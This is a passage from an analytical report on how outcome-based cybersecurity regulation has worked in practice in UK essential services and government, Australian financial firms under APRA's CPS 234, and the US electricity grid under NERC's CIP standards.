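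DCMS's estimate for compliance work is almost certainly too low. Seventeen organisations reported compliance costs averaging about £152,000 a year. Their total was around £2.6 million, more than twice what DCMS estimated for all 605 organisations. One of the seventeen reported £1 million and more than 2,000 hours of staff time, but the other sixteen still spent about £1.6 million, which is more than the estimate.

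DCMS reached its lower figure by assuming that about half of organisations had no such costs. For most of the rest, it allowed 24 hours a year of lawyers' and managers' time, close to the original forecast. For those that disputed the forecast, it used the average for the whole survey, £36,720, which was far below what they had reported.

If that survey average held for every organisation, compliance work would cost about £22 million a year, or roughly a fifth of added security spending instead of about 1 percent. This estimate may be too high, since organisations with large bills had the most reason to describe them. Most respondents could not say whether the government's forecasts were accurate for them, possibly because they could not separate the cost of the regulations from their other security spending.

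DCMS asked what the regulations would have to prevent to cover their cost, rather than putting a monetary value on their benefits. Their total discounted cost is about £872 million over ten years, or £87 million a year. WannaCry, the ransomware outbreak that hit the National Health Service in 2017, cost an estimated £92 million in lost output and IT work. The regulations would therefore need to prevent nearly one attack of that size every year.

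Including harm to the public lowers the threshold. The WannaCry estimate leaves out the effect on patients of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Researchers at Cambridge modelled a far larger event, a sophisticated attack on electricity distribution in south-east England, and put the losses to business sectors at £11.6 billion or more. Preventing one such attack would cover the cost of the regulations for over a century. The case for the regulations depends heavily on how likely a disaster is and how much improved security reduces that likelihood. The review could not measure either.

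### Thirteen incidents, then twelve

Regulated organisations reported 13 incidents in 2019 and 12 in 2020, not all of them necessarily cyber attacks. That is about a third of the 39 a year that the UK government gave as its best estimate in 2018. In its summary of costs, the government instead compares the 2019 figure with 1,348 a year, which the main text of the review identifies as the upper limit of the forecast. That comparison makes the shortfall look like about 99 percent rather than two thirds.

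DCMS attributed the low numbers largely to the definition of a reportable incident, which covers only events that materially disrupt a service. An intruder could spend months in a water company's network and steal the passwords to its pumps, and the company would have nothing to report as long as the water kept flowing. Seven of nine regulators thought the reporting thresholds were too high, but most operators found them appropriate.

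Other evidence suggests there were many more attacks. Organisations in the same sectors informally told the NCSC about far more incidents than they reported to regulators, though the government keeps the number secret. In a survey cited by DCMS and commissioned by Bridewell, a security consultancy, about 86 percent of critical infrastructure organisations had detected an attack in the previous year, and 93 percent of those had suffered at least one successful attack. A security consultancy has an interest in such findings, and a "successful" attack may have been minor. But these doubts can't explain such a wide gap between the survey results and the 12 reports.

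Some organisations may also have held back reports for fear of being fined. DCMS found signs of this fear, although reporting an incident is not in itself a ground for a penalty. However, 45 percent of operators said the regulations had made them more willing to tell their regulator about incidents below the reporting threshold.

The narrow definition weakens the regime as well as any evaluation of it. A regulator that lets operators choose their own controls needs to find out which choices fail. If the law doesn't require operators to report most failures that stop short of an outage, the regulator learns about them late or never, and cannot warn other operators that made the same choice.

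### Government departments and GovAssure

Central government relied on self-assessment until 2023. The Government Security Group, the part of the Cabinet Office responsible for the government's own security, asked departments to grade themselves against minimum cybersecurity measures. It estimated from their answers that 25 percent of government organisations met the minimum standards in 2022. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, describes the data behind this estimate as "limited and subjective".

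In April 2023 the group began using the Cyber Assessment Framework through a scheme called GovAssure. A department identifies the IT systems critical to its most important services. It then agrees with the group which outcomes it has to achieve, given its role, its IT, how likely attackers are to target it and how much risk it is prepared to take. The department rates itself, independent reviewers check the ratings, and the department and the group agree on a plan to fix the most urgent problems.

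Departments still had a say in all four decisions. They named the critical systems, helped set the target, chose their own controls and gave themselves a first rating. The biggest change was that someone else now checked that rating.

In the first year, which ran to July 2024, 35 departments assessed 72 systems, and independent reviewers examined 58 of them. The auditors count agencies and other attached public bodies as departments. According to the National Audit Office, GovAssure data showed "significant gaps" in departments' cyber resilience. Several fundamental controls were at low levels of maturity, including tracking equipment and software, monitoring for attacks, and planning responses. The Government Security Group told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

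The auditors drew these findings from the GovAssure data as a whole. They do not say that reviewers found every weakness in each of the 58 systems, or that all 58 failed.

The two results measure different things, so they cannot show that independent reviewers caught departments exaggerating. The 25 percent is a share of organisations, measured against a common minimum in 2022. A year or two later, GovAssure assessed individual systems, all of them critical, against outcomes set for each department. A department could have met the old minimum and fallen short of its new target even if its security had not changed.

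The earlier self-assessments already implied that three-quarters of government organisations were below the minimum, but the auditors complained that the answers did not give officials a good understanding of how secure departments or particular systems were. A fair test of self-assessment would compare the department's rating with the reviewer's for the same outcome on the same system. GovAssure's two-stage design makes this comparison possible, but the auditors' main findings describe the security gaps, not how often reviewers disagreed with departments.

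GovAssure also left out what may be the weakest systems. The group excluded legacy technology (outdated systems still in use) because many of the recommended controls were based on good practice for modern systems and would not apply to it. Departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024 and rated 28 percent of them high for both the likelihood and the impact of operational and security problems. Because GovAssure excluded these systems, officials still lacked a detailed assessment of the risk.

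Better information did not quickly produce better security. The group had agreed on improvement plans with departments by August 2024, but by November it had not asked for progress updates. Departments could not confirm funding for the plans until the government finished its 2025 spending review. Some had cut back their security programmes since January 2023 to pay for other priorities. One in three cybersecurity posts in central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker. The National Audit Office concluded that the government had not improved fast enough to meet its goal of being "significantly hardened" against attack by 2025.

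Later official statements give no sign of a quick recovery. Michael Brunton-Spall of the Government Cyber Unit described "extremely low levels of resilience" in government and the public sector in evidence to a House of Lords committee (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). His judgement is consistent with the first GovAssure results, but it covers more organisations and is not a score, so it can't show whether the 35 departments have improved since.

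### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government announced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024 and introduced it in the House of Commons in 2025. It had not become law by early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was due to return to the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

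The bill would correct the main fault that the 2022 review found in incident reporting. Organisations would have to report significant incidents that affect the security of their systems even if no service stops immediately. They would send the regulator and the NCSC a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. According to Business Quarter, digital providers, data centres and managed service providers (which run other organisations' IT) would also have to identify customers that an incident has probably harmed and keep them informed.

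If the yearly number of reports then rises from 12 to several hundred, the new definition will be the most likely reason.

Reform of the regime has been slow, although its supporters value its flexibility. In January 2022, DCMS proposed widening incident reporting and including managed service providers. Operators can change their controls whenever attackers change their methods, but the government needed an act of Parliament to change the definition of an incident and to bring in new kinds of company. DCMS also proposed in 2022 that ministers be given powers to update the regulations without a new act each time.

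The bill makes reporting duties more specific, but it is less clear whether it does the same for security measures. The provisions that Business Quarter describes set deadlines and specify whom to notify, but they do not list controls that operators must install. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reported in August that the government was considering further measures for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers. Such a ban would be a prescriptive rule in an area that the 2018 regulations left to operators' judgement.

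More detail may come after the bill passes. An amendment the government proposed on 19 October would help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. These rules could specify only outcomes or require particular controls, so the bill alone does not determine how prescriptive the British regime will become.

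The Lords committee that heard Brunton-Spall's evidence said the bill offered "useful baseline requirements" but was too limited in scope, and urged ministers to make sure regulators had the resources to enforce them. In October the Lords had defeated the government in two votes, one of them in favour of regular reviews of whether the law was fit for purpose. Martin notes that most of the public sector would remain outside the bill. A water company that neglects its security can be fined millions of pounds under the existing regulations, while the main pressure on most government departments would still come from the Cabinet Office, auditors and Parliament.

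## Australian banks, insurers and pension funds: independent audits of an outcome-based standard

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and most pension funds, which Australians call superannuation funds. In 2019 it gave them a security duty about as open-ended as Britain's "appropriate and proportionate measures", and it later made them hire outside auditors to check whether they were meeting it.

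### Security in proportion to the threat

APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 234 Information Security* (2019) was the regulator's first binding standard on the subject, according to the law firm Allens (2018), so it did not replace a checklist. In *Information security* (2018), a response to comments on the draft, APRA explained that the standard turned key principles from existing guidance into requirements. Firms could already choose their own controls, but from July 2019 APRA could hold them to account for poor choices.

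Under the central duty, a firm must maintain security "commensurate with the size and extent of threats to its information assets" and good enough to keep the business running soundly. The board of directors is ultimately responsible. A national bank with millions of online customers needs stronger defences than a small insurer, but the standard gives no scale for working out how much stronger. It is more specific about how a firm must manage its security:

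- The firm must rate all its data, software and hardware by the harm that would follow if an asset became unavailable or if someone exposed or altered it.
- Its controls must match those ratings and the threats, including for assets that suppliers manage.
- Skilled specialists who are "functionally independent" must test the controls under a systematic programme. The firm must also test its incident response plans every year.
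- It must tell APRA within 72 hours of learning of an incident that had, or could have had, a material effect. It has 10 business days to report a material weakness that it does not expect to fix promptly.

The reporting duty therefore covers near misses, which the British regulations left out.

Many of the 39 responses to the draft asked APRA to limit the standard to important assets. APRA refused, because an attacker can use a seemingly trivial system to reach an important one. It relaxed the deadlines, which the draft had set at 24 hours for incidents and five business days for weaknesses.

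APRA made the first of the four decisions, what is covered, by including every asset. Firms choose how to group and rate their assets, so a bank can treat its internet banking system as one asset or rate each database and application separately. The firm also decides how much security is enough and which controls to use. APRA does not approve a plan in advance, as the TSA does for pipelines, or set a target profile, as British regulators do. The firm's own testers and internal auditors judge first whether it has met the standard, and APRA's supervisors can disagree with them. A firm that misjudges what "commensurate" means may learn this only after an attack.

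APRA expected the standard to cost firms a combined A$6.7 million a year on average. Spread over 300 firms, that is about A$22,000 each, a small fraction of the £167,000 per organisation that the British government estimated for added security spending. None of the respondents had used the government's costing tool, so APRA relied on a few rough estimates and its own assumptions about firms' size and staffing. The costs it lists include changing contracts and classifying assets, but not buying new security controls. The actual cost was probably much higher for any firm that had to strengthen its defences.

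### Auditors chosen by the firms they audit

After a small pilot in 2021, APRA began assessing more than 300 firms in four groups, or tranches. It calls these tripartite assessments because they involve the regulator, the firm and an independent auditor. The firm appoints and pays the auditor to assess it against CPS 234, and APRA receives the report.

Like Britain's GovAssure, the scheme adds an outsider's assessment to the organisation's own. The auditor does not run the systems, so it has no reason to hide mistakes in how they are run. A firm cannot ignore a bad report without APRA knowing, because APRA receives it too. A regulator with hundreds of reports can also look more closely at any that seem unusually favourable.

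But the firm is still the auditor's client. An auditor who hopes for more work from a bank has a reason to go easy on it, and the standard's open wording leaves room to do so. Suppose a pension fund lets members withdraw savings with only a password and argues that its fraud monitoring makes up for the risk. If the auditor accepts that these controls are commensurate with the threat, it would be hard to prove the auditor wrong. The auditor has much less room for leniency when checking whether the fund tested its response plan last year.

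To measure how firms' choice of auditor affects audit findings, APRA could choose the auditors for a random sample of firms and compare their findings with those from the other firms. Its published results contain no such comparison.

### Six gaps and no failure rates

APRA published the first results on 5 July 2023, according to Mallesons' *APRA finds gaps in compliance with CPS 234* (2023). APRA's *Cyber security stocktake exposes gaps* covers about 24 percent of regulated firms and describes six common gaps.

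The first was that firms had not properly identified their critical and sensitive assets. Some had no clear criteria for what made an asset critical, some had let their asset registers go out of date, and some had not identified any of the assets that suppliers managed for them. This is a serious failing under a standard that lets firms set their own level of protection, because the regulator has not decided for them how strongly to protect each asset. An insurer that does not know a supplier holds its customers' medical records cannot make that decision.

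Firms also knew too little about their suppliers' security. They often relied only on a supplier's self-assessment of its controls, with no independent testing, so anything a bank told APRA about those controls would rest on the same self-assessment.

The third gap was in how firms tested their own controls. Some testers were not functionally independent, although the standard explicitly requires them to be. APRA advises firms to use specialists who have no operational responsibility for the controls they test. Otherwise, the administrator who grants staff access to a payment system could also be the one checking that the right people have it. Some firms also had not kept the evidence behind their test results, so nobody could check the testers' conclusions.

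The other three gaps affected what happens when security fails or someone needs to find a weakness:

- Some firms had no incident response plan, or did not regularly review or test the one they had.
- Internal auditors sometimes lacked the security skills to test controls.
- Contracts with critical suppliers did not require them to report serious incidents and weaknesses to APRA.

All six gaps are in the management of security, where the standard is most specific and an auditor can most easily find fault. We cannot tell from them how often the controls themselves were too weak for the threat, which is the central issue in the standard.

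APRA did not say how many firms had each gap, so "common" could mean a third of them or nearly all. In reply to a freedom of information request, APRA (2023) said it had received reports on 55 banks and other deposit-takers, 12 insurers and 9 pension funds. The total of 76 is close to 24 percent of some 300 firms, so these were probably the first tranche. If so, the results mainly describe banks and offer little evidence about pension funds. The applicant also asked what percentage of the firms complied with CPS 234, and APRA replied that it did not have this information available. Either nobody had counted, or APRA had no agreed way to decide from a report whether a firm met such a broad standard.

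Mallesons expected findings from the remaining tranches during 2023. APRA's *Additional insights on common cyber resilience weaknesses*, a later letter to all regulated firms, describes further problems but again gives no rates. Some firms had no complete list of their privileged accounts, which give wide control over a system. Others repeatedly tested the same few systems. Testing was already among the gaps in the first tranche, so the problem persisted, but without rates nobody outside APRA can tell whether it had become less common.

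### Extra capital for Medibank

Medibank, Australia's biggest health insurer, suffered a breach in October 2022. The attacker took personal data on 9.7 million people, including former customers, and published it on the dark web, according to Rappler. In June 2023 APRA (2023) announced that it would require Medibank to hold A$250 million more capital because of weaknesses in its information security. Medibank's shares fell as much as 4.6 percent that day.

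Unlike a fine, the increase lets Medibank keep the money, but the company has to hold it as a buffer instead of paying it to shareholders or spending it on growth. If Medibank could otherwise earn five percentage points more on that money, the requirement costs it A$12.5 million a year. The requirement lasts until Medibank completes an agreed programme of improvements to APRA's satisfaction, so the company has a financial reason to finish quickly. This partly corrects firms' tendency to choose a level of protection based only on their own losses.

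Medibank had already fixed the weaknesses that let the attacker in. APRA acted because the company still had work to do elsewhere in its security and data management. Under a broad duty, a regulator can find a firm's overall security inadequate even after the firm has fixed the weaknesses an attacker used.

APRA's requirement that Medibank hold an extra A$250 million in capital was still in place on 30 June 2026, three years after it began, according to Medibank's *Financial results for year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). By then the company described its security improvements as largely embedded. The extra A$250 million was a third of the capital APRA required for Medibank's health fund. Medibank also spent A$34.9 million that year on security improvements, legal work and other costs of the breach, down from A$39.7 million the year before. Its spending in a single year was more than five times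 what APRA had expected CPS 234 to cost the whole industry annually.

### A minimum for pension funds

APRA's guidance had long identified where a password alone was likely to be too weak. Its letter on multi-factor authentication, sent before the first audit results came out, repeated three examples: privileged access, remote access to important systems, and high-risk activities such as transferring money to a third party. But APRA still told firms that the strength of authentication should be proportionate to the information it protected, so a pension fund could read the letter and decide that its existing controls were enough.

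In March and April 2025, criminals used stolen passwords to get into members' accounts at five large pension funds. They took some members' retirement savings, according to Financial Standard's *Super funds to take stock of information security controls*. APRA later described the overall impact as "contained". The attackers used "credential stuffing", which means trying passwords from earlier leaks in case people had reused them. A second authentication factor is a standard defence.

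On 10 June 2025, APRA sent the chairs of all pension fund boards a letter, *Information Security Obligations and Critical Authentication Controls*. It sets multi-factor authentication or an equivalent as the minimum for all privileged access and all high-risk activities, including withdrawals and changes to members' details. Funds had until 31 August to assess their own controls. A fund that fell short had to report a material weakness or explain why its other controls made the weakness immaterial. It also had to tell APRA which executives were accountable for complying with CPS 234. Funds that the attacks had directly affected could not rely on a self-assessment and had to have their authentication controls reviewed separately in a "special purpose engagement".

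Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA's blunt warning to RSE licensees regarding CPS 234* (2025) concluded that APRA appeared "to have lost all patience" with the funds.

### Bendigo Bank and the password "123456"

The first court case came from a less sophisticated failure, in which an attacker got into 257 customer accounts at Alliance Bank, a network belonging to Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, in March 2023. The attacker made 286 unauthorised transactions worth about A$490,000, according to APRA. The bank recovered all but about A$140,000 and reimbursed every affected customer.

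Bendigo's settings allowed very weak passwords and let many accounts share the same password, according to Mina Martin in *Bendigo Bank admits breaching accountability laws over 2023 cyber attack*. Colliander (2026), in *Bank lät 1 598 konton ha lösenordet ”123456*, reported that 1,598 accounts used "123456" and that some of the flaws had been discovered three years before the attack. According to APRA's *Originating application* (2026), a supplier hosted the banking system and the bank's failings began in June 2020.

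The bank admitted that it lacked adequate authentication controls for these customers and had no systematic programme for testing them, which CPS 234 requires. On 24 November 2026 the Federal Court approved a penalty of A$8 million, about 16 times the amount stolen. APRA separately placed conditions on Bendigo's licence over "significant, longstanding" weaknesses in how it managed non-financial risks more generally.

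The penalty rested on the Banking Act as well as CPS 234. MinterEllison's *APRA v Bendigo and Adelaide Bank* explains that the bank had breached its duties under the Act to act with due skill, care and diligence and to have named executives responsible for every part of its operations. Because Bendigo admitted the breaches and agreed to the penalty, the two sides did not have to argue in court about how much security is "commensurate".

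Under a rule banning common passwords, a single check would have exposed the fault. But the rule might not have made the bank act sooner, because some of the weaknesses had been known for a long time. APRA didn't apply to the court until nearly three and a half years after the attack, so other banks could learn only slowly from enforcement what the standard means.

### How far the standard has become a checklist

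APRA's *CPG 234 Information Security* (2019), the guidance that accompanies the standard, gives examples of controls but says they are not "exhaustive compliance checklists". The 2025 letter came close to turning those examples into a checklist for authentication at pension funds. A fund can still use an equivalent control, much as a New York firm can with its security chief's approval, but it now has to justify any shortfall to APRA. Before the letter, APRA would have had to show that the fund's choice was inadequate.

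The change is smaller elsewhere. In its letter on common weaknesses, APRA recommends but does not require measures from the Essential Eight, the Australian government's list of basic security controls. It does ask firms to check themselves for the weaknesses it describes, and they must report any gap that could materially affect their risks or finances. Firms still choose their own controls, but APRA expects them to address a growing list of subjects.

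APRA has done the same with artificial intelligence. In late 2025 it reviewed how selected large banks, insurers and pension funds were using AI, and in April 2026 it sent all regulated firms a list of common weaknesses and expectations (APRA, 2026). APRA announced that it had found security practices struggling to keep up with the pace of change. In *APRA's AI letter*, Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) argue that these expectations go "materially beyond" the wording of CPS 234 and two related standards.

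Letters let APRA respond quickly. CPS 234 took eight months to go from draft to final text, while the pension funds had their new minimum within about three months of the attacks. But a firm that reads only the standard will not learn what APRA now expects.

APRA does not regard the standard as the problem. In 2018 it called its principles-based approach appropriate, and in 2023 it said the purpose of CPS 234 was to ensure a "baseline" of security. In a 2025 letter, it blamed a gap between its expectations and pension funds' practices. Its guidance had identified high-risk transactions as a place for stronger authentication since 2019, so the funds had notice. But the guidance left them to decide whether they needed it, and some did not act until criminals had taken members' savings and APRA had set a minimum and a deadline.

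## US electricity: utilities that decided for themselves what was critical

Australian auditors found that some financial firms had not properly identified their critical assets. American power companies had the same problem more than a decade earlier. Far more depended on their identifying these assets correctly, because the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the US grid set out detailed controls but required companies to apply them only to assets they had labelled critical themselves.

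### Detailed controls for a list the utility wrote

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the standards, began as a voluntary industry body after a blackout in 1965. A 2005 law let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) choose one organisation to write and enforce binding standards for the grid, and FERC chose NERC. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to change it, but it must give weight to NERC's technical expertise. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025), a law-journal history, describes the arrangement as a novel use of industry self-regulation.

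NERC's cybersecurity rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. According to FERC (2008), they replaced a voluntary 2003 standard under which companies certified the security of their own control centres. FERC approved the first eight binding standards in January 2008.

The first of the eight standards required each company to devise its own method of assessing risk and use it to list its critical assets. NERC defined these as facilities, systems and equipment whose loss or degradation would affect the reliability of the grid. The company then listed its "critical cyber assets", the computers and networks essential to running the critical assets. The other seven standards protected the assets on this second list. Among other things, companies had to check the criminal records of people with access, train them, set up electronic and physical perimeters, and prepare recovery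 plans.

The company therefore decided what the rules covered, but the standards largely specified the controls it needed. It also certified its own compliance, though NERC's regional bodies could audit it. Unlike the TSA's pipeline directive, the standards included no step for a regulator to add to the list in advance.

This gave companies a reason to keep their lists short. A utility that named a control centre as critical had to secure it to the full standards, while one that named nothing had little to do beyond repeating the assessment each year and having a senior manager sign the empty list. FERC (2011) counted companies with critical cyber assets separately from those without when it estimated the standards' paperwork burden.

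FERC saw some of the danger from the start. In 2008 it told NERC to remove wording that let companies rely on "reasonable business judgment" or simply accept a risk. It also called for outsiders to review companies' lists of critical assets, but in September 2011 it was still asking NERC for a way to review them.

### The 2009 survey

In *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (2009), a letter to the industry, NERC's chief security officer Michael Assante reported that only 31 percent of the companies that responded had listed at least one critical asset for the second half of 2008, and 23 percent had listed a critical cyber asset. The share that listed a critical asset was 29 percent among companies that owned or operated power plants and under 63 percent among owners of transmission lines and substations.

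One innocent explanation is that most of the smaller companies registered with NERC own nothing that would deserve the highest priority. Assante accepted that this partly explained the overall figure, and he even counted it as progress towards concentrating protection where it mattered. The percentages are also shares of companies, not of equipment, so the owner of one small plant counts as much as the owner of twenty large ones.

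But Assante doubted that small companies could account for all of it, particularly among owners of generation and transmission. He suspected that engineers were applying the wrong test. They design the grid to keep running after the most severe single failure, and sometimes after several, so few assets look critical when the test is the random breakdown of one piece of equipment. But an attacker can strike many assets at once from a distance, and can misuse equipment as well as disable it.

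Assante thought many companies had used an "add in" approach, which starts by assuming nothing is critical. He suggested a "rule out" approach, which treats every asset as critical until the company shows otherwise.

Suppose a utility has 30 substations, and the grid could survive the loss of any one of them. Under the "add in" approach, its engineers start with an empty list and add each substation whose failure alone would destabilise the grid. None meets that test, so the list stays empty.

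Under the "rule out" approach, the engineers start with all 30 on the list. They can remove 18 that serve small towns and have no remote connection. The other 12 share a maintenance login and together carry a third of the region's power. These 12 stay on the list because the engineers can't show that an attacker with that login would do no harm.

The two approaches also differ when nobody knows whether a substation shares the login. "Add in" leaves the substation unprotected, while "rule out" keeps it protected. "Rule out" is safer, but the utility will sometimes pay to protect equipment that does not need it.

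Assante asked companies to redo their assessments. He also said that NERC and its regional bodies would look into why so many had reported no critical assets.

### A formula that left out the control centre

Audits soon turned up some poor methods. In a digest of enforcement cases, the law firm White & Case describes one company whose method was printed copies of the standard with handwritten notes that it owned none of the listed assets. Another company had considered only 21 of its 28 assets.

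The most serious case in the digest, from January 2012, involved a company that performed tasks for an organisation registered with NERC. The company's method rated its primary control centre as highly critical, but it also dropped any asset with a risk level below one, which took the control centre off the list. The digest does not give the formula, but multiplying harm by likelihood could easily produce this result. If a company scores the harm from losing a control centre at 9 out of 10 and puts the chance of attack at 10 percent, the risk is 0.9, so a low guess about the chance of attack removes an asset that the company correctly judged to be critical.

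The enforcers rated this group of violations a moderate risk and found no actual effect on the grid, partly because the companies were already preparing to comply.

They rated almost every other case in the digest as minimal. In about half of them, the company still turned out to have no critical assets after it corrected its method or paperwork. These cases support the innocent explanation for small companies, but they are much weaker evidence about large ones, because most came from a simplified procedure that NERC used for lesser violations.

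### Seventeen fixed criteria

NERC eventually stopped letting companies decide for themselves which assets were critical. It reviewed the methods of many companies of different sizes and concluded that those methods generally failed to identify all critical assets. In February 2011 it proposed 17 fixed, "bright-line" criteria that every company would use as a checklist. For example, a power plant was critical if it could produce 1,500 megawatts, and so was any transmission facility operating at 500 kilovolts or more.

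FERC's 2011 proposal to approve the criteria, *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards*, includes NERC's survey figures on the difference the criteria would make.

| Type of asset | Critical under companies' own methods | Critical under the fixed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Substations of 500 kilovolts or more | 270 | 437 |
| Control centres | 425 | 553 |
| Share of substations of 300 kilovolts or more | 50% | 70% |

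On these figures, companies had left out 167 of the 437 highest-voltage substations, or 38 percent. This is the best measure of how far their own lists fell short, but it depends on voltage being a fair test of importance. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, objected that voltage and megawatts do not show whether an asset matters to reliability, and wanted companies to keep making their own assessments alongside the criteria. NV Energy, a Nevada utility, argued that the change would add facilities whose protection offered little extra defence against a widespread attack.

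The objection is weaker for control centres. Each one directs equipment at many sites, so an intruder there could cause the simultaneous failures that Assante described. The criteria added 128 control centres, an increase of 30 percent.

The criteria did not widen coverage everywhere, as fewer power plants below about 300 megawatts counted as critical than before. Many assets that did count were still not subject to the security controls, because their computers did not meet the separate definition of a critical cyber asset. For example, "blackstart" generators can start without outside power and help restore the grid after a blackout. NERC expected 507 of them to count as critical, but found that 273 of those had no critical cyber assets.

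FERC approved the criteria in April 2012, in *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards*, partly because they would protect more assets. Another reason was that companies' lists varied from region to region in ways that NERC could not easily explain. A single set of criteria is also easier to audit than hundreds of private methods. FERC also argued that an interconnected grid is only as secure as its weakest link. A utility with a careless method could expose a stricter neighbour, which could do nothing about it.

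FERC also saw a drawback to published thresholds, because attackers can use them to learn which kinds of equipment fall outside the rules. A company's private list doesn't reveal this, even if the list is worse.

NERC's proposed severity scale for violations rated a company's failure to produce a list of critical assets as severe, even if the list would have been empty, but had no rating for leaving a critical asset off the list. FERC made NERC add a rating for that.

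These figures measure coverage, not security. FERC did not base its decision on a count of attacks, and such a count would have been hard to interpret because the original standards required companies to report incidents related to their critical cyber assets. A utility that had named no such assets had nothing to report under those standards.

### Impact tiers and the argument over self-correction

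The 17 criteria never took effect in that form. In November 2013, FERC approved a more thorough revision in *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) and let companies skip straight to it, with at least two years to comply. Utilities therefore kept using their own methods for more than six years after Assante's letter.

Version 5 replaced the choice between critical and not critical with three levels of impact. Large control centres are high impact. Other important control centres, large power plants and major transmission facilities are medium impact. Every other computer system that could affect the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes is low impact. A company can still assign a system to the wrong level, but it can no longer exempt a system from the rules by deciding that the system is unimportant.

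At first, companies needed only policies on security awareness, physical security, electronic access and incident response for systems in the lowest tier. The standards did not require specific controls or give auditors a way to judge whether a company had done enough. FERC told NERC to correct this and let it choose between listing controls and finding another solution.

Version 5 took away companies' power to decide what was covered, but it gave them more say over some controls. For malicious software, a company had to document how it dealt with the risk on each system, but it could choose the technique. NERC wanted rules that would still make sense when technology changed.

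NERC also wanted to change what counted as a violation. It added wording to 17 requirements under which companies would "identify, assess, and correct" their own deficiencies. Utilities had complained that the old standards allowed no mistakes, even in tasks they performed thousands of times. The energy company NextEra argued that one error among thousands of correct actions did not always deserve the legal attention given to a possible violation.

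For example, Version 5 requires a company to revoke a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours. If a utility with 1,000 departures a year takes 30 hours to complete one revocation, it has broken the standard under a strict reading. But under NERC's wording, the late revocation might count only as a deficiency, provided the company's own checks caught and corrected it.

FERC sympathised with the aim but refused the wording. It gave these reasons:

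- Nobody could say whether the words created a new duty to have a self-correction process, or only described how to meet the existing one. Utilities that supported the wording disagreed with each other about this.
- NERC had not defined any of the key terms. "Assess" could mean a quick look at one mistake or a full investigation of its cause.
- There was no deadline. A company could put off looking for problems until just before an audit, correct them then, and claim never to have violated the standard.
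- An auditor would have no basis for telling a good self-correction programme from an inadequate one.

NERC replied that companies could best define the terms for their own systems, and offered to explain the details after approval. FERC would not approve a rule before knowing what it meant. It suggested that NERC pursue the same goal through enforcement, by stating clearly when it would overlook a minor violation.

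### Risk-based audits and self-logging

NERC took up the suggestion and replied to FERC's order with the *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which included an exhibit on applying risk-based monitoring and enforcement to Version 5. FERC's *Order on Electric Reliability Organization Reliability Assurance Initiative and Requiring Compliance Filing* (2015) approved the broader programme, on condition that NERC write it into its formal rules and report on it within a year.

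Before 2015, NERC's regional bodies audited companies on a three- or six-year cycle. Under the programme, they now assess how much harm each company could do to the grid, based on its equipment, location, connections and record, and use the result to decide what to examine. Companies can also volunteer for a review of their internal controls. If those controls work well, auditors may test less; otherwise, the audit keeps its original scope.

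Under a new procedure, a regional body can treat a minimal-risk violation as a "compliance exception", which carries no penalty, but the company must fix the problem within 12 months. A violation does not count as minimal-risk just because it caused no harm, since the company may have been lucky.

Companies with good track records can log minimal-risk violations themselves instead of reporting each one. The regional body decides which companies may do this based on six criteria, including past honesty in reporting, prompt repairs and audit performance. It reviews the logs periodically and presumes that the entries qualify as compliance exceptions.

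Self-logging gives companies back some discretion, but with safeguards the original standards lacked. A company has to earn the privilege, can lose it, and must show its entries to an outsider. But the company is still the first to judge how serious its violation was, and it has a reason to rate it low.

The *Risk Assessment Guidelines* (2024) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies, show how much depends on that judgement. A sample table rates each violation by how much power it could interrupt and the chance of that happening. If a company thinks a violation could interrupt 2,000 megawatts and puts the odds at 1 in 10,000, the risk is minimal and the company can log the violation. At odds of 1 in 1,000, which few people could tell apart from 1 in 10,000 for a cyberattack, the risk is moderate and the company must report it.

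ReliabilityFirst describes two frequent errors that make violations look less serious. Companies define the potential harm too narrowly, or they lower their estimate of it because they have security tools. Those tools may make an attack less likely, but they do not limit the damage if the attacker gets past them.

As an example of the narrow view, ReliabilityFirst describes a company that fails to patch a device inside its protected network. The company rates the potential harm as minimal because the device controls nothing, but an intruder could use it to reach every other system on that network. Assante had warned about the same mistake in 2009, when companies judged substations one at a time.

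ReliabilityFirst can withdraw self-logging from a company that repeatedly gives ratings it can't support. Its guidelines show that some companies underrate their violations, but they don't include figures on how often this happens or how many companies have lost the privilege.

Penalty figures would not show whether the programme worked, because some violations that might once have led to a formal notice now end as compliance exceptions. Penalties could therefore fall after 2015 even if companies complied no better. Repeated exceptions are also ambiguous. NERC argued that they may be evidence that a company is good at finding its own mistakes. That is sometimes true, but it means a company that keeps making the same mistakes is harder to recognise.

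### What auditors found in 2025

FERC's staff have led their own audits every year since fiscal year 2016, alongside the audits by NERC's regional bodies. *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) reports that most of the processes the staff examined met the mandatory requirements. But some companies had again rated their control centres too low, this time under the fixed criteria.

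A control centre that runs power plants is rated medium impact if its plants on one interconnected grid can together produce 1,500 megawatts. Some companies had counted only their large plants and left out small generators connected to local distribution networks. Many of these generators produce less than 10 megawatts, but auditors found companies running more than 500 of them, with a combined capacity above 1,700 megavolt-amperes (a unit close to megawatts).

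Suppose a control centre runs 1,300 megawatts of large plants and 100 small generators of 3 megawatts each. The total is 1,600 megawatts, so the control centre needs the medium-impact controls. If the company leaves out the small generators, the total falls below the threshold and the control centre needs only the lightest protection. FERC's staff had pointed out as early as 2017 that the small generators count.

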